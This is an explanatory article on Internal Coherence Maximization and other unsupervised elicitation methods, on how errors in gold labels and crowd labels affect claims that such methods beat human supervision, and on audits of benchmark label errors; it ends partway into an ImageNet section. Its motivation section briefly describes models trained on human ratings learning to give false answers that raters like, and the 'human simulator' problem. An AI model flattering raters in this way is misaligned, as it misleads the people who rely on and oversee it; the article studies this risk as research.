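# Noisy gold labels and what it means for unsupervised elicitation to beat human supervision

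## What unsupervised elicitation is and which labels a comparison uses

Unsupervised elicitation is a family of techniques for getting a language model to apply its existing knowledge to a task without giving it human labels for that task. A label is the answer attached to an item, such as "true" or "false" for a claim, or "A" or "B" for the better of two chatbot replies. Normally, researchers train the model on labels that people supply. In unsupervised elicitation, the model produces the labels, and researchers then train or prompt it with them.

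The central example is Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) reported in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* that ICM matched training on gold labels and outperformed training on crowd labels. Gold labels are the ones a study treats as correct, though they usually come from people and some are wrong. Crowd labels come from paid non-experts, often with one label per item. A claim to have beaten human supervision therefore compares several sets of fallible labels, and its meaning depends on which were used for training and which for scoring.

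### Base models, prompts and training

Developers build a language model in two stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text and other material. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably answer questions. Post-training adapts the base model to a purpose, such as being a chat assistant.

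Researchers can direct a base model to a task with few-shot prompting or fine-tuning. Few-shot prompting puts labeled examples in the prompt before the new item and does not change the model's weights (its internal numerical settings). A prompt with no examples is called zero-shot. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on a set of examples.

Labels also affect chat assistants indirectly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers collect human preferences between replies and fine-tune a language model on them, called a reward model, to give any reply a single quality score. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to produce replies that score highly, so an error in the preference labels can end up in the assistant's behavior.

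"Elicitation" implies that the model had the ability before training. In *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues filled few-shot prompts with random labels, half "true" and half "false". Depending on the dataset, this closed 53 to 93 percent of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and accuracy with gold-label prompts. Random labels carry no information about which answers are right, so the gain most likely came from examples that made the task and the answer format clear. When they enlarged the training set from about 2,000 items to about 30,000, fine-tuning on gold labels gained roughly 10 percentage points, while their label-free methods gained less, gained nothing or collapsed. They infer that the larger runs probably taught the model something new.

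### Why do without human labels

Researchers study unsupervised elicitation because they worry about tasks that people judge badly. A model trained on human demonstrations can copy the mistakes in them, and a model trained on human ratings can learn to give false answers that raters like. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues describe the risk as training models to tell people what they want to hear. The problem will probably grow as models take on work that fewer people can check.

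*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two responses. Easy-to-hard generalization trains a model on easy items with reliable labels, in the hope that the skill carries over to hard ones. Unsupervised elicitation works directly on the hard items, without labels. ICM is one such procedure. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) lists others that have matched fine-tuning on ground-truth labels, including debate between models and repeated training on a model's own answers.

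"Unsupervised" here means only that the method uses no task labels. It still depends on people, who wrote most of the text the base model learned from and who write the prompt that names the task ("more helpful and harmless") and any consistency rules. Lao (2026), in *Position*, makes a similar point about computer vision, where "unsupervised" models learn from photographs that people chose to take, frame and collect.

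### The three jobs that labels do

In a typical comparison, one model learns from human labels, called the training labels, and another learns from labels it produced itself. Researchers score both models against a separate set of labels, called the test labels. Many studies also measure how well people do the task by having some people answer test items and scoring their answers in the same way.

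Two experiments by Wen and colleagues fill these roles differently. The first used Alpaca, a collection of user queries with two replies each, where the task is to pick the more helpful and harmless reply. The training labels came from one annotator per item, and the test labels came from a majority vote among four. In the second experiment, the task was to pick which of two blog posts was more likely to be by a man. The human training labels came from recruited annotators, and the test labels came from the bloggers' own statements of their gender. Human skill was estimated at 60 percent, based on five annotators working on 100 test items.

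An invented example shows how each kind of label can be wrong independently of the others. A shirt costs 40 dollars after a 20 percent discount, and the claim to be judged is that it cost 48 dollars before the discount. The claim is false, since 20 percent off 50 dollars gives 40, but it is an easy mistake to make because adding 20 percent to 40 gives 48. Studies normally keep training and test items apart, but suppose for simplicity that this one claim goes to three groups of people, one for each job.

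| Where the mistake falls | Training label | Test label | Answer in the human-skill estimate | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | True | False | False | The human-trained model learns from a bad example; the scoring is sound |
| Test | False | True | False | Every model or person who answers correctly loses a point |
| Human-skill estimate | False | False | True | Both models' scores are sound; people look worse at the task |

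In the middle row, a model that adds the 20 percent back will answer "true", match the faulty test label and gain a point for its mistake. Such an item is a shared error, meaning that the model and the gold label are wrong in the same way.

### Random and systematic errors

A worker who understands the shirt problem may still click the wrong button. That error is random because it doesn't depend on the problem's content. A worker who adds the 20 percent back makes a systematic error. That worker and others with the same misconception will repeat it on similar problems.

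Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a model from survey research to separate the sources. They write the error that annotator *i* makes on item *j* on occasion *t* as a sum:

error = β*ⱼ* + ρ*ᵢ* + σ*ᵢⱼₜ*

The first term is the difficulty of the item, which affects everyone who labels it. The second is the annotator's stable tendency. In one of their invented examples, an annotator twice rejects the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures, while a colleague twice accepts it. The third is a momentary lapse, such as when someone who knows that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth marks the claim false on a second viewing. Asking more people averages out lapses and reduces the effect of individual tendencies where people differ, but it helps much less with an item that misleads nearly everyone.

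Real crowd labels contain both kinds of error. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, 2021) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to relabel 50,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. Single labels were wrong about 18 percent of the time. A majority vote of three workers, with ties broken at random, cut that to 9 percent. If the workers had erred independently and spread their mistakes evenly over the nine wrong classes, the vote would have cut it to about 6 percent. The extra errors come from photographs that several workers mislabeled, and the mistakes clustered in look-alike classes such as trucks and automobiles.

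Statisticians distinguish three kinds of label noise. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) calls noise "completely at random" if every item has the same chance of a wrong label, "at random" if the chance depends only on the item's true class, and "not at random" if it also depends on the item's features. Items that are hard for people to label produce the last kind, which is the hardest to correct.

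### Questions without a single answer

Some disagreements involve no error. For example, two careful people can differ over whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive, and both can stand by their answers a month later.

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to tell the two cases apart. Four annotators labeled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote a reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own reason. In one pair, the first sentence gave the price of a newspaper insert as perhaps "as low as 5 or 6 cents" and the second gave it as up to 5 dollars. The annotators initially used all three labels, but only "neither"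 remained after the review, because the first sentence gives no maximum.

By this test, 188 of the 500 items had at least one error. The items came from a pool selected for disagreement, so this rate doesn't show how common errors are in ordinary datasets. The more informative result is that items still had an average of 1.5 accepted labels after the errors were removed. Chew and colleagues analyzed the same data and found that the odds of a label departing from the consensus were about nine times as high on ambiguous items. However, they identified ambiguity from the annotators' own answers, which accounts for some of the link. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites earlier work on the same sentence task in which disagreement persisted even as researchers collected more ratings.

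When an item has two defensible answers, a majority vote still produces a gold label, and a model that gives the other answer loses a point without having made a mistake. Comparisons of chatbot replies for helpfulness probably include many such items. For these items, "more accurate than people" has no clear meaning, and a score shows only whose judgment the model matches.

### Four things that "beats human supervision" can mean

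The phrase can refer to any of four claims, listed here from weakest to strongest. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a published win should count only toward the claims its evidence supports.

1. Agreement: the model agrees better with the test labels than a model trained on human labels does.
2. Better labels: the model is more accurate than the human labels it replaced.
3. Better than the labelers: the model is more accurate than the people who made those labels.
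4. New knowledge: the model knows things that no available person could tell it.

Accuracy directly measures how often a model's predictions match the gold labels, and Wen and colleagues define their main metric this way. An experiment can show that one model agrees with the test labels more than another, even if those labels are wrong, as long as both models are tested on the same items and neither is handicapped in training.

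To show that the model's labels are better than the ones they replaced, researchers need someone better informed to judge the training items again, so they can count the errors in both sets of labels. The human-trained model's test score can't replace this check, because a model can become more accurate than its own training labels. If workers misclick on a tenth of discount problems, the other nine-tenths of the labels still fit the correct rule, and the model may learn that rule and apply it almost everywhere. But if most workers add the 20 percent back, the model will probably learn to make that mistake too.

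Comparing a model with the labelers themselves is harder, because a label records what someone answered under particular conditions, which may fall well short of what they can do. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined how popular language benchmarks measured the human scores that models were overtaking. The workers for one reading test earned an average of $3.60 an hour. On another test, people answered only 100 questions, or 3 percent of the test set used for models. On a third, the human score came from marking one worker's answers against those of other workers, which probably understated human performance. A sound test would give people time, clear instructions and a reason to take care, and would mark them and the model on the same items against answers more reliable than either's.

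The claim of new knowledge is part of an older problem called eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report what it represents about the world when people cannot check the report. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) repeats the standard distinction between a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents, and a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would infer from the evidence at hand. The two give the same answer wherever people judge correctly, so an ordinary benchmark cannot separate them. Testing the claim requires items that the best available people get wrong or have no answer for, and whose correct answers can be established some other way.

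The word "available" matters in the blog task because the annotators could not tell who had written a post, but the bloggers could, and their statements became the test labels. A model that outscores the annotators has picked up something they missed, but a person could still have told the researchers the same thing. Canavan and colleagues point out that tasks beyond human ability would have no such labels to score against, so a method could fail without anyone noticing. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect the simple label-free methods they tested to bring out superhuman knowledge, because people hold some false beliefs that are prominent and consistent with one another. Labels that follow such a belief can look as coherent as labels that follow the truth.

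## How Internal Coherence Maximization labels data without human labels

ICM takes a base model, a set of unlabeled items and a simple rule about which labels contradict each other, and searches for labels that fit together. Wen and colleagues turn every task into judging claims true or false. The prompt for each item ends with "I think this Claim is", and the model's probabilities for "True" and "False" as the next word determine the label. One claim in their TruthfulQA task is that San Francisco and Los Angeles get less rainfall than Boston. In the task of comparing two chatbot replies, the claim is that reply A is more helpful and harmless than reply B.

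### The score

ICM scores a whole set of labels at once. The first part of the score, mutual predictability, measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. ICM hides one item's label, puts every other labeled item in the prompt and reads off the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. It repeats this for each item and adds up the logarithms:

P(D) = Σ*ᵢ* log p(y*ᵢ* | x*ᵢ*, all other labeled items)

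Here D is the labeled set, xᵢ is an item and yᵢ is its label. A label the model predicts with certainty adds 0 and any other label adds a negative number, so P(D) is never above 0. It is close to 0 when the labels follow a pattern the model can learn from the examples.

Unfortunately, the easiest pattern to pick up is the same label every time. If every example in the prompt says "True", the model will confidently predict "True" for the next item, whatever the claim. The second part of the score therefore counts contradictions:

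I(D) = Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* c(x*ᵢ*, y*ᵢ*, x*ⱼ*, y*ⱼ*)

The function c equals 1 if the labels on items *i* and *j* contradict each other and 0 if they don't. Because the double sum covers each pair in both orders, one contradictory pair adds 2. For questions with several candidate answers, the rule is that two different answers cannot both be true. For comparisons, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true. The full score is

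U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

where α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* gives a theoretical reason to prefer coherent labels. A base model assigns a probability to any set of answers, and in information theory a more probable set has a shorter description. Choosing the most coherent answers therefore means choosing the simplest ones, as measured by the base model. The paper argues that a pretrained model is the best practical measure of simplicity because it comes closest to the process that generated the data. Coherent answers can still be wrong, for example when they reflect a common misconception.

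### Scoring four claims by hand

The example below takes three arithmetic claims from Wen and colleagues' illustration and adds a fourth, "6 + 2 = 9". The probabilities are invented, the logarithms are natural, and α is 1 to keep the sums simple.

| 3 + 4 = 7 | 5 + 5 = 8 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 6 + 2 = 9 | Probability of each label given the other three | P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
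| True | False | True | False | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| True | True | False | False | 0.6, 0.3, 0.3, 0.6 | −3.43 | 0 | −3.43 |
| True | True | True | True | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | −0.21 | 2 | −2.21 |

The correct labels score highest. The labels in the middle row don't contradict each other, but they follow no rule that the model could use to predict one from the rest. Labels that are all "True" are the easiest to predict, and they score lower than the correct labels only because 5 + 5 cannot equal both 8 and 10.

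The example also shows two weaknesses in the score. Labeling all four claims "False" breaks no rule, because two different answers can both be wrong, and it would beat the correct labels if the model again predicted each label at 0.95. The penalty for contradictions is small when α is 50, the value Wen and colleagues start from. The all-"True" row would then score −12.3, higher than the correct row's −21.1. They report that maximizing U(D) alone left many contradictions, so the search also repairs contradictions directly.

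### The search

With two possible labels per item, 2,000 items have 2 to the power of 2,000 possible labelings, far too many to check. ICM instead builds up a good labeling one item at a time:

1. Pick a few items at random, typically eight, give them random labels and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another item. It may already have a label, so the search can return to earlier mistakes. Unlabeled items that the consistency rule ties to labeled ones are about 100 times as likely to come up.
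3. Give the item whichever label the model finds more probable, with the current labeled set in the prompt.
4. If the new label contradicts an existing one, compare the consistent ways of labeling the two items and take the one with the highest score.
5. Compare the new set's score with the old one. Keep the change if the score rose. If it fell, keep the change with a probability that depends on the size of the drop and on how long the search has run.

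Wen and colleagues illustrate one pass through these steps with a labeled set that contains "5 + 5 = 8" and "3 + 4 = 7", both marked "True". The search picks "5 + 5 = 10", and the model rates "True" as the more likely label, which contradicts the label on "5 + 5 = 8". Keeping the old label and marking the new claim "False" gives a score of −8.3. Changing the old label to "False" and marking the new claim "True" gives −0.3, so ICM chooses the second option and corrects the earlier error. Without this repair before scoring, a correct new label could be rejected because it contradicts wrong ones already in the set.

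The old set scored −0.2, so even this good change lowers the score by 0.1. Small drops are normal because each new item adds a term that is zero or negative. If ICM accepted only improvements, the labeled set would hardly grow.

The rule for accepting drops comes from simulated annealing, a search technique that tolerates bad moves early on and fewer of them later. ICM keeps a change that lowers the score by Δ with probability exp(−Δ/T). The "temperature" T falls with the number of steps *n*:

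T = 10 / (1 + 0.99 log *n*), with a minimum of 0.01

T starts at 10 and falls to about 1.3 by step 1,000. A drop of 0.1 is therefore accepted 99 percent of the time at first and 92 percent of the time at step 1,000, while the acceptance rate for a drop of 5 falls from 61 percent to 2 percent.

The method's settings also have to be chosen without human labels. If the search rejected too many labels, Wen and colleagues lowered α to 20 or 30, based on the speed of the search on the training items rather than on accuracy. They chose to start with eight labels after preliminary trials. The model performed near chance with no starting labels, and the search often got stuck when every item started with a random label or a zero-shot guess. When they started a TruthfulQA search from eight wrong labels, accuracy fell moderately, but the search did not collapse, because later steps could correct the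 early labels.

Wen and colleagues then removed the consistency rule to test its contribution. On the chatbot comparisons, the search almost always gave every example the same label. This rarely happened on TruthfulQA, where results got only moderately worse. They concluded that mutual predictability matters most and that the rule mainly prevents the search from collapsing to a single label, though a note later added to their announcement expresses more doubt about the role of mutual predictability.

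ICM takes a lot of compute because each check of the score requires a prediction for every label in the set. Wen and colleagues report two to four search steps per item on average, but Shrivastava and colleagues point out that the number of model runs grows with the square of the number of items. Labeling 256 items with a 70-billion-parameter model took them hours on four high-end chips. The labeled examples also have to fit in one prompt, which rules out long texts.

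For the longer texts used to train a chat assistant, Wen and colleagues built a variant that replaces the long prompt with fine-tuning. The base model first labels every item. The variant then splits the items into groups, fine-tunes a copy of the model on all groups but one, and uses that copy to relabel the group left out. When labels conflict, it keeps the one predicted with the most confidence and changes the others to be consistent with it. After several rounds, each label is what a model trained on the other groups would predict, which approximates mutual predictability.

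### Where the labels in each comparison came from

Wen and colleagues prompted or fine-tuned the base model with ICM's labels and, separately, with gold labels. The test labels came from a different source in each of the four tasks.

TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite popular falsehoods, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the questions themselves, along with sets of true and false answers to each. They took true answers from Wikipedia or another listed source, and found extra false ones by searching the internet for misconceptions and conspiracy theories on the subject (quoted in *UHGEval*, 2023). The gold label on an answer therefore reflects a researcher's reading of published sources.

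GSM8K is a set of 8,500 grade-school math problems that take two to eight steps to solve. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, hired people to write the problems and worked solutions. For GSM8K-verification, Wen and colleagues used new solutions written by language models, and the task was to judge whether each was correct. A correct solution needed both the right final answer and sound reasoning, since faulty reasoning can also reach the right number, as Cobbe and colleagues had noted. Wen and colleagues therefore had another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, check the intermediate steps against the human-written ones. The gold labels are thus partly Claude's judgments and include any mistakes it made.

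The step check also limits which consistency rules are safe. In their tests on this dataset, Shrivastava and colleagues required solutions with the same final answer to have the same label. That rule forces an error when one solution is sound and another reaches the same answer by luck. The rule Wen and colleagues describe, that two different answers cannot both be true, avoids this problem.

The Alpaca task uses crowd labels for both training and testing. Wen and colleagues credit the original Alpaca release, but the preference labels probably come from a follow-up project, *AlpacaFarm* (2023). Its five student authors labeled a shared set of comparisons and picked 25 on which most of them agreed. They used these 25 to test applicants and hired the 16 annotators whose answers best matched their own. Annotators could mark a reply as better or only slightly better. About 18 percent of the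 collected labels were "slightly better", and the researchers treated these the same as stronger preferences in their training experiments.

The table below adds the blog task, which uses the bloggers' self-reports.

| Task | Human or gold labels used for training | Test labels | Accuracy of the resulting models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-verification | Final answer, plus steps checked by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Same method; 2,971 items | ICM 77.0%, gold labels 78.1% |
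| TruthfulQA | The dataset's own true and false answers | Same source; 1,000 items | ICM 90.9%, gold labels 92.0% |
| Alpaca | One crowd label per item | Majority of four human labels; 933 items | ICM higher than crowd labels |
| Author gender | Bloggers' self-reports (gold); recruited annotators (human) | Bloggers' self-reports | ICM and gold labels about 80%; annotators themselves about 60% |

### Results on GSM8K and TruthfulQA

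Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model for GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter one for TruthfulQA. Each training set had 2,560 items. On both tasks, the model trained on ICM's labels scored 1.1 percentage points lower than the model trained on gold labels.

The gap between the two models is small enough to be chance. On TruthfulQA, 1.1 points is 11 items out of 1,000. If the models gave different answers on 100 items, and each was equally likely to match the gold label, chance would typically produce a gap of about 10 items. On GSM8K, the gap is about 33 items out of 2,971. If the models differed on 15 percent of the items, chance would typically produce a gap of about 21. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because several test items can come from the same question, and a model that misunderstands the question may get all of them wrong. "Matched" is a fair description,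 though the gold-label model scored slightly higher both times.

Both models scored far above the same base models without examples, which got about 48 percent on GSM8K and 60 percent on TruthfulQA. On each task, ICM closed roughly 96 percent of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and accuracy with gold labels. Much of this gain may come from making the task clear to the model, since Shrivastava and colleagues recovered a large share of the gap with random labels. They also found that the consistency rule for TruthfulQA used the gold labels to group the answers, which may have raised ICM's score.

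ICM also beat three stronger alternatives:

- **Chat models.** ICM scored well above Llama's official chat model prompted without examples. That model had been through extensive post-training on human feedback, but Wen and colleagues note that, as far as they know, it had no direct training on these tasks. The result shows that general post-training didn't bring out the skill, and not that ICM beats human labels for the task itself.
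- **Labels from GPT-4o.** Training on labels from this OpenAI model gave lower accuracy than training on ICM's labels.
- **Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS).** This earlier label-free method looks for a direction in a model's internal activity that gives opposite values to a claim and its negation. Wen and colleagues describe it as moderately better than zero-shot prompting and well short of training on labels. They attribute the weakness to its reliance on consistency alone, because many features other than truth also take opposite values on a claim and its negation. However, when Shrivastava and colleagues applied a version of mutual predictability to the model's internal activity, it performed about as well as CCS, and often close to a method trained on labels. The datasets may simply have been easy for both.

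On TruthfulQA, ICM fell moderately short of gold labels with the 8-billion-parameter model and matched them only with the 70-billion-parameter model. This fits the idea that ICM draws on what a model has already learned, since the larger model has learned more.

ICM beat crowd labels on Alpaca and recruited annotators on author gender. Wen and colleagues' summary lists GSM8K, TruthfulQA and Alpaca together, which could read as three wins over human supervision, but neither GSM8K nor TruthfulQA shows ICM beating people.

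### What a match can mean when gold labels contain errors

Some of the gold labels on both tasks are wrong. *KisMATH* (2025) drew 1,000 problems from the GSM8K test set and reviewed those where the answer from OpenAI's o3 model differed from the official one. The review found 11 wrong answers and 9 ambiguous questions, together about 2 percent of the sample. It would have missed any problem where o3 gave the same wrong answer. A single wrong official answer can make several labels wrong in GSM8K-verification, because correct solutions are then labeled false and a solution with the same mistake can be labeled true.

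For TruthfulQA, Lin and colleagues asked an outside researcher to choose between one true and one false answer on 100 questions, and the researcher disagreed with their labels on 7. A second person answered 250 questions with internet access, and Lin and colleagues marked 6 percent of those answers false. They suspect that both people made some mistakes, so the labels' true error rate may be lower.

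These errors in the test labels set a ceiling on the score that even a perfect predictor would be expected to get. If 6 or 7 percent of the TruthfulQA test labels were wrong, a model that answered every item correctly would score only 93 or 94 percent. The two trained models scored 90.9 and 92.0 percent, so neither had much room to show an advantage. On GSM8K, the ceiling is probably well above 90 percent and both models scored below 80 percent, so the likely limit there is the ability of the 8-billion-parameter model.

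Two models with equal scores can also differ in real accuracy. Suppose that 60 of the 1,000 TruthfulQA test labels are wrong. If the ICM-trained model answered all 60 of those questions correctly, those answers were marked wrong, and its real accuracy is 96.9 percent. If the gold-trained model repeated all 60 mistakes, its real accuracy is 86.0 percent. If the roles were reversed, the real accuracies would be 84.9 percent for the ICM-trained model and 98.0 percent for the gold-trained model. So the same scores are consistent with the ICM-trained model being 10.9 percentage points better or 13.1 points worse. Neither extreme is likely, because both models start from the same base model and probably give the same answer on most of the disputed items. But the scores alone cannot rule out a real difference of a few points in either direction.

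ICM's labels can be less accurate than gold labels and still produce a model that scores as well, or nearly as well. Wen and colleagues tested whether label accuracy explained their results by adding random errors to a set of labels until its accuracy matched that of ICM's labels. Prompts with ICM's labels always led to substantially better test scores than prompts with the randomly corrupted labels. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels, including the wrong ones, are closer to the model's understanding of the task. ICM's errors may be ones the model would make anyway, whereas random errors conflict with that understanding.

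## Measuring how often the gold labels are wrong

An audit estimates how often gold labels are wrong by having people judge some of the items again, more carefully or with better information than the original labelers. The estimate depends on which items the auditors check and how many mistakes they can recognize. Published audits have found error rates from under 1 percent to over 40 percent.

### How to audit a set of gold labels

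The simplest method is to draw items at random, label them again without looking at the gold labels, and count how many gold labels were wrong. The precision of the estimate depends mostly on the number of items checked and hardly at all on the size of the dataset, so the sample can be small. If 15 of 300 sampled labels are wrong, the estimated error rate is 5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 8 percent. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) tested a rule for stopping an audit once the estimate is precise enough. The test data were 301,353 words and punctuation marks from news articles, with tags marking the names of people, places and organizations. About 1.2 percent of the tags were wrong, and the audit typically reached its target precision after fewer than 300 checks.

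Auditors can also collect several labels per item. Other researchers gathered about 50 votes on each image in the test set that matches the small photographs Wei and colleagues relabeled. Guo (2026) reports in *Hard or Mislabeled?* that the most common vote differed from the gold label on 0.8 percent of these images.

On harder questions, a mismatch with the gold label may be the checker's mistake. For GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, experts answered questions written by others in their field and matched the writer's answer 65 percent of the time. In a quarter of the mismatches, the experts described their own mistakes, according to a blog post hosted by NYU and written by one of the dataset's creators. That left up to 26 percent of the questions in doubt.

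Checking every item is expensive, so many auditors first flag suspicious labels and check only those. Confident learning does this with a model trained on the labels being audited. Auditors split the data into parts, train the model on all but one, and have it predict the labels of the part left out. They flag an item when the model confidently predicts a different label. In 2021, researchers applied the method to ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio, and had crowd workers check the flagged labels. On average, 51 percent of the flagged labels were wrong, which led to an estimate that at least 3.3 percent of labels were wrong on average across the test sets.

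Strong models that were not trained on the dataset can also be used to flag suspect labels. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) gave 20,986 test items to 114 models and flagged the items on which stronger models were less likely than weaker ones to match the gold label. About 81 percent of the flagged items had a wrong label or no single best answer. Cruder flags can be much less reliable. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged cybersecurity questions when at least half of the models agreed on an answer other than the gold one. An AI model with web search then checked about 1,000 of these and judged the gold label wrong in 24 percent and right in 65 percent.

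In the last step, adjudication, a better-informed judge decides which answer was right. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) sorts apparent model errors into three groups: the model was wrong, the grading program failed to recognize a correct answer, or the problem or its reference answer was defective. Only the third group counts toward the error rate of the gold labels.

The number of errors found also depends on how strict the judge is. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), three AI models judged 450 flagged items from a test set of human preferences between chatbot replies. One model found 191 errors. At least two models agreed on 118 errors, and all three agreed on only 38.

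### Errors that flagging misses

Auditors who check only the items where a model disagrees with the gold label miss the errors that the model and the label share, such as the one in the shirt problem.

Guo's results show how many errors can go undetected this way. He ran public image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people have relabeled twice. A typical classifier rejected 53 percent of the wrong labels and agreed with the other 47 percent. Requiring more classifiers to disagree with a label before flagging it made the flags more reliable but caught fewer errors. When all 66 classifiers disagreed with a label, it was wrong 61 percent of the time, but these cases made up only about a fifth of all the wrong labels.

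Guo also asked two recent language models that process images as well as text to judge the labels directly, and counted a label as wrong only when both models rejected it. This method found 47 percent of the wrong labels in a random sample. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers failed on them, it found one of the 14 wrong labels that a human annotator had found.

Confident learning is especially vulnerable to this problem because its model learns from the labels under audit. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, points out that when the same mistake runs through a dataset, the model learns it as the rule and becomes confident in it. The alternative is to have people review the labels, which took seven annotators about two years for that collection.

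A remedy that takes less work is to check a random sample of the unflagged items as well. Land and Bikel flagged 874 items, of which about 710 were bad. Only 3 percent of the roughly 18,300 unflagged items were bad, but that adds about 550 more. Flagging therefore missed about two in five bad items. Even this count may be too low, because it relies on GPT-5.4's summary of several strong models' judgments and would miss any error those models share with the gold labels.

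### Error rates in language, mathematics and coding

MMLU is a popular multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts review 100 random questions from each subject, tracing them to their original sources where possible. More than 9 percent of the reviewed questions had an error. Adjusting for the number of questions in each subject gave an estimate of 6.5 percent for the whole test.

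The error rate varied widely by subject. In virology, 57 percent of the questions had an error, and about a third of the questions had a wrong gold answer. One gold answer recommended sending European and American army teams to West Africa as the best way to prevent Ebola outbreaks. Other questions lacked necessary context or had two correct options. In law and formal logic, models matched the gold answers about as often on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, or more often. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorized the published answers, which would lead them to share the same errors.

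For GSM8K, the math problems behind one of the ICM comparisons, the best evidence comes from reviews of flagged items. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) built cleaned-up "platinum" versions of 15 older benchmarks in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They inspected every sampled question that at least one of several leading models got wrong. Out of 300 GSM8K questions, they removed 26 as badly written and corrected the answer to one other. One of the removed problems gives the number of cow stalls as ten at the start and twenty at the end. The 27 questions they removed or corrected make up 9 percent of the sample, although the paper gives a figure of 5 percent elsewhere.

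The *KisMATH* review put the total at about 2 percent. Both reviews found wrong official answers in about 1 percent of questions or fewer, so they differ mainly over which questions are too unclear to use. Vendrow and colleagues call their counts a lower bound because their method misses a bad question if every model gives the official answer. Land and Bikel found that errors from GSM8K carried over into later benchmarks built on it, sometimes repeated across many variants of one question.

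Harder problems can have far more errors, and experts can miss most of them. FrontierMath is a set of advanced math problems that mathematicians wrote and peer-reviewed. Its developer, Epoch AI, originally had a random subsample reviewed a second time and estimated that 1 problem in 20 needed correction. In a May 2026 update to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, it reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to the June changelog of *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). That is 42 percent of the original 350, a figure that *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) also gives. Because the earlier estimate came from a random sample, the most likely reason it was so low is that the reviewers overlooked errors.

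*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) translates 50 theorems into a formal language that a computer can check. The translations were reviewed by hand, but AI models then found mistakes in 11 of them. For seven other theorems, the models found that the published paper had left out an assumption, which made the theorem false as stated.

Gold labels generated by a program can also be wrong. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a tax benchmark whose answer program omitted a rule that one amount cannot fall below zero. Restoring the rule changed 27 of 300 answers. This error is systematic because the program repeats it in every case where the rule matters.

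Two other audits show which part of an item tends to be wrong. For *SALUS* (2026), two PhD students checked coding tasks that ask for a database query. They recorded 166 errors, and in 134 of them the gold query did not answer the question. *Jais 3* (2026) reviewed Arabic test questions that strong models had missed, and about half of the questions it removed had a wrong gold answer. Both results suggest that wrong gold answers are a more common problem than unclear questions, though neither figure is an error rate for the benchmark.

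### The dispute over TruthfulQA's labels

For TruthfulQA, the best estimates are still the disagreement rates of 6 and 7 percent from Lin and colleagues' own checks. In an online discussion in early 2025, a critic said many of the labels were bad. One of the dataset's authors replied that the critic had pointed to only one question, and that the two simply disagreed about it. The author acknowledged that TruthfulQA, like almost all such benchmarks, contains mistakes, and said the team would do various things differently if it started again.

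The critic accepted the point about evidence but objected that about 60 percent of the listed sources were Wikipedia pages. The critic also suggested leaving out questions that are contested or whose answers change over time.

One disputed question can't show that errors are common, so the author was right to ask for more evidence. But the objection about sources matters for the ICM comparison, because language models also learn from Wikipedia. If an article is wrong, the model's answer and the gold label may well contain the same error. Flagging labels that differ from the model's answers would miss these errors.

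An audit would therefore need people to check a random sample against independent sources. It should sample whole questions, because *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa* explains that many of the reference answers are paraphrases of one another, so one mistaken belief can produce several wrong labels. That post revises the answer format in response to *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025), which criticized patterns that give away the right option, a separate problem from wrong labels.

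### ImageNet as the precedent

Image recognition had this problem earlier. ImageNet's validation set contains 50,000 photographs, each labeled with one of 1,000 classes. Its builders searched the web for pictures of each class and asked crowd workers whether each picture showed that class. A worker asked about a "quill" might accept a picture of a feather boa, because the question didn't offer "feather boa" as an option.

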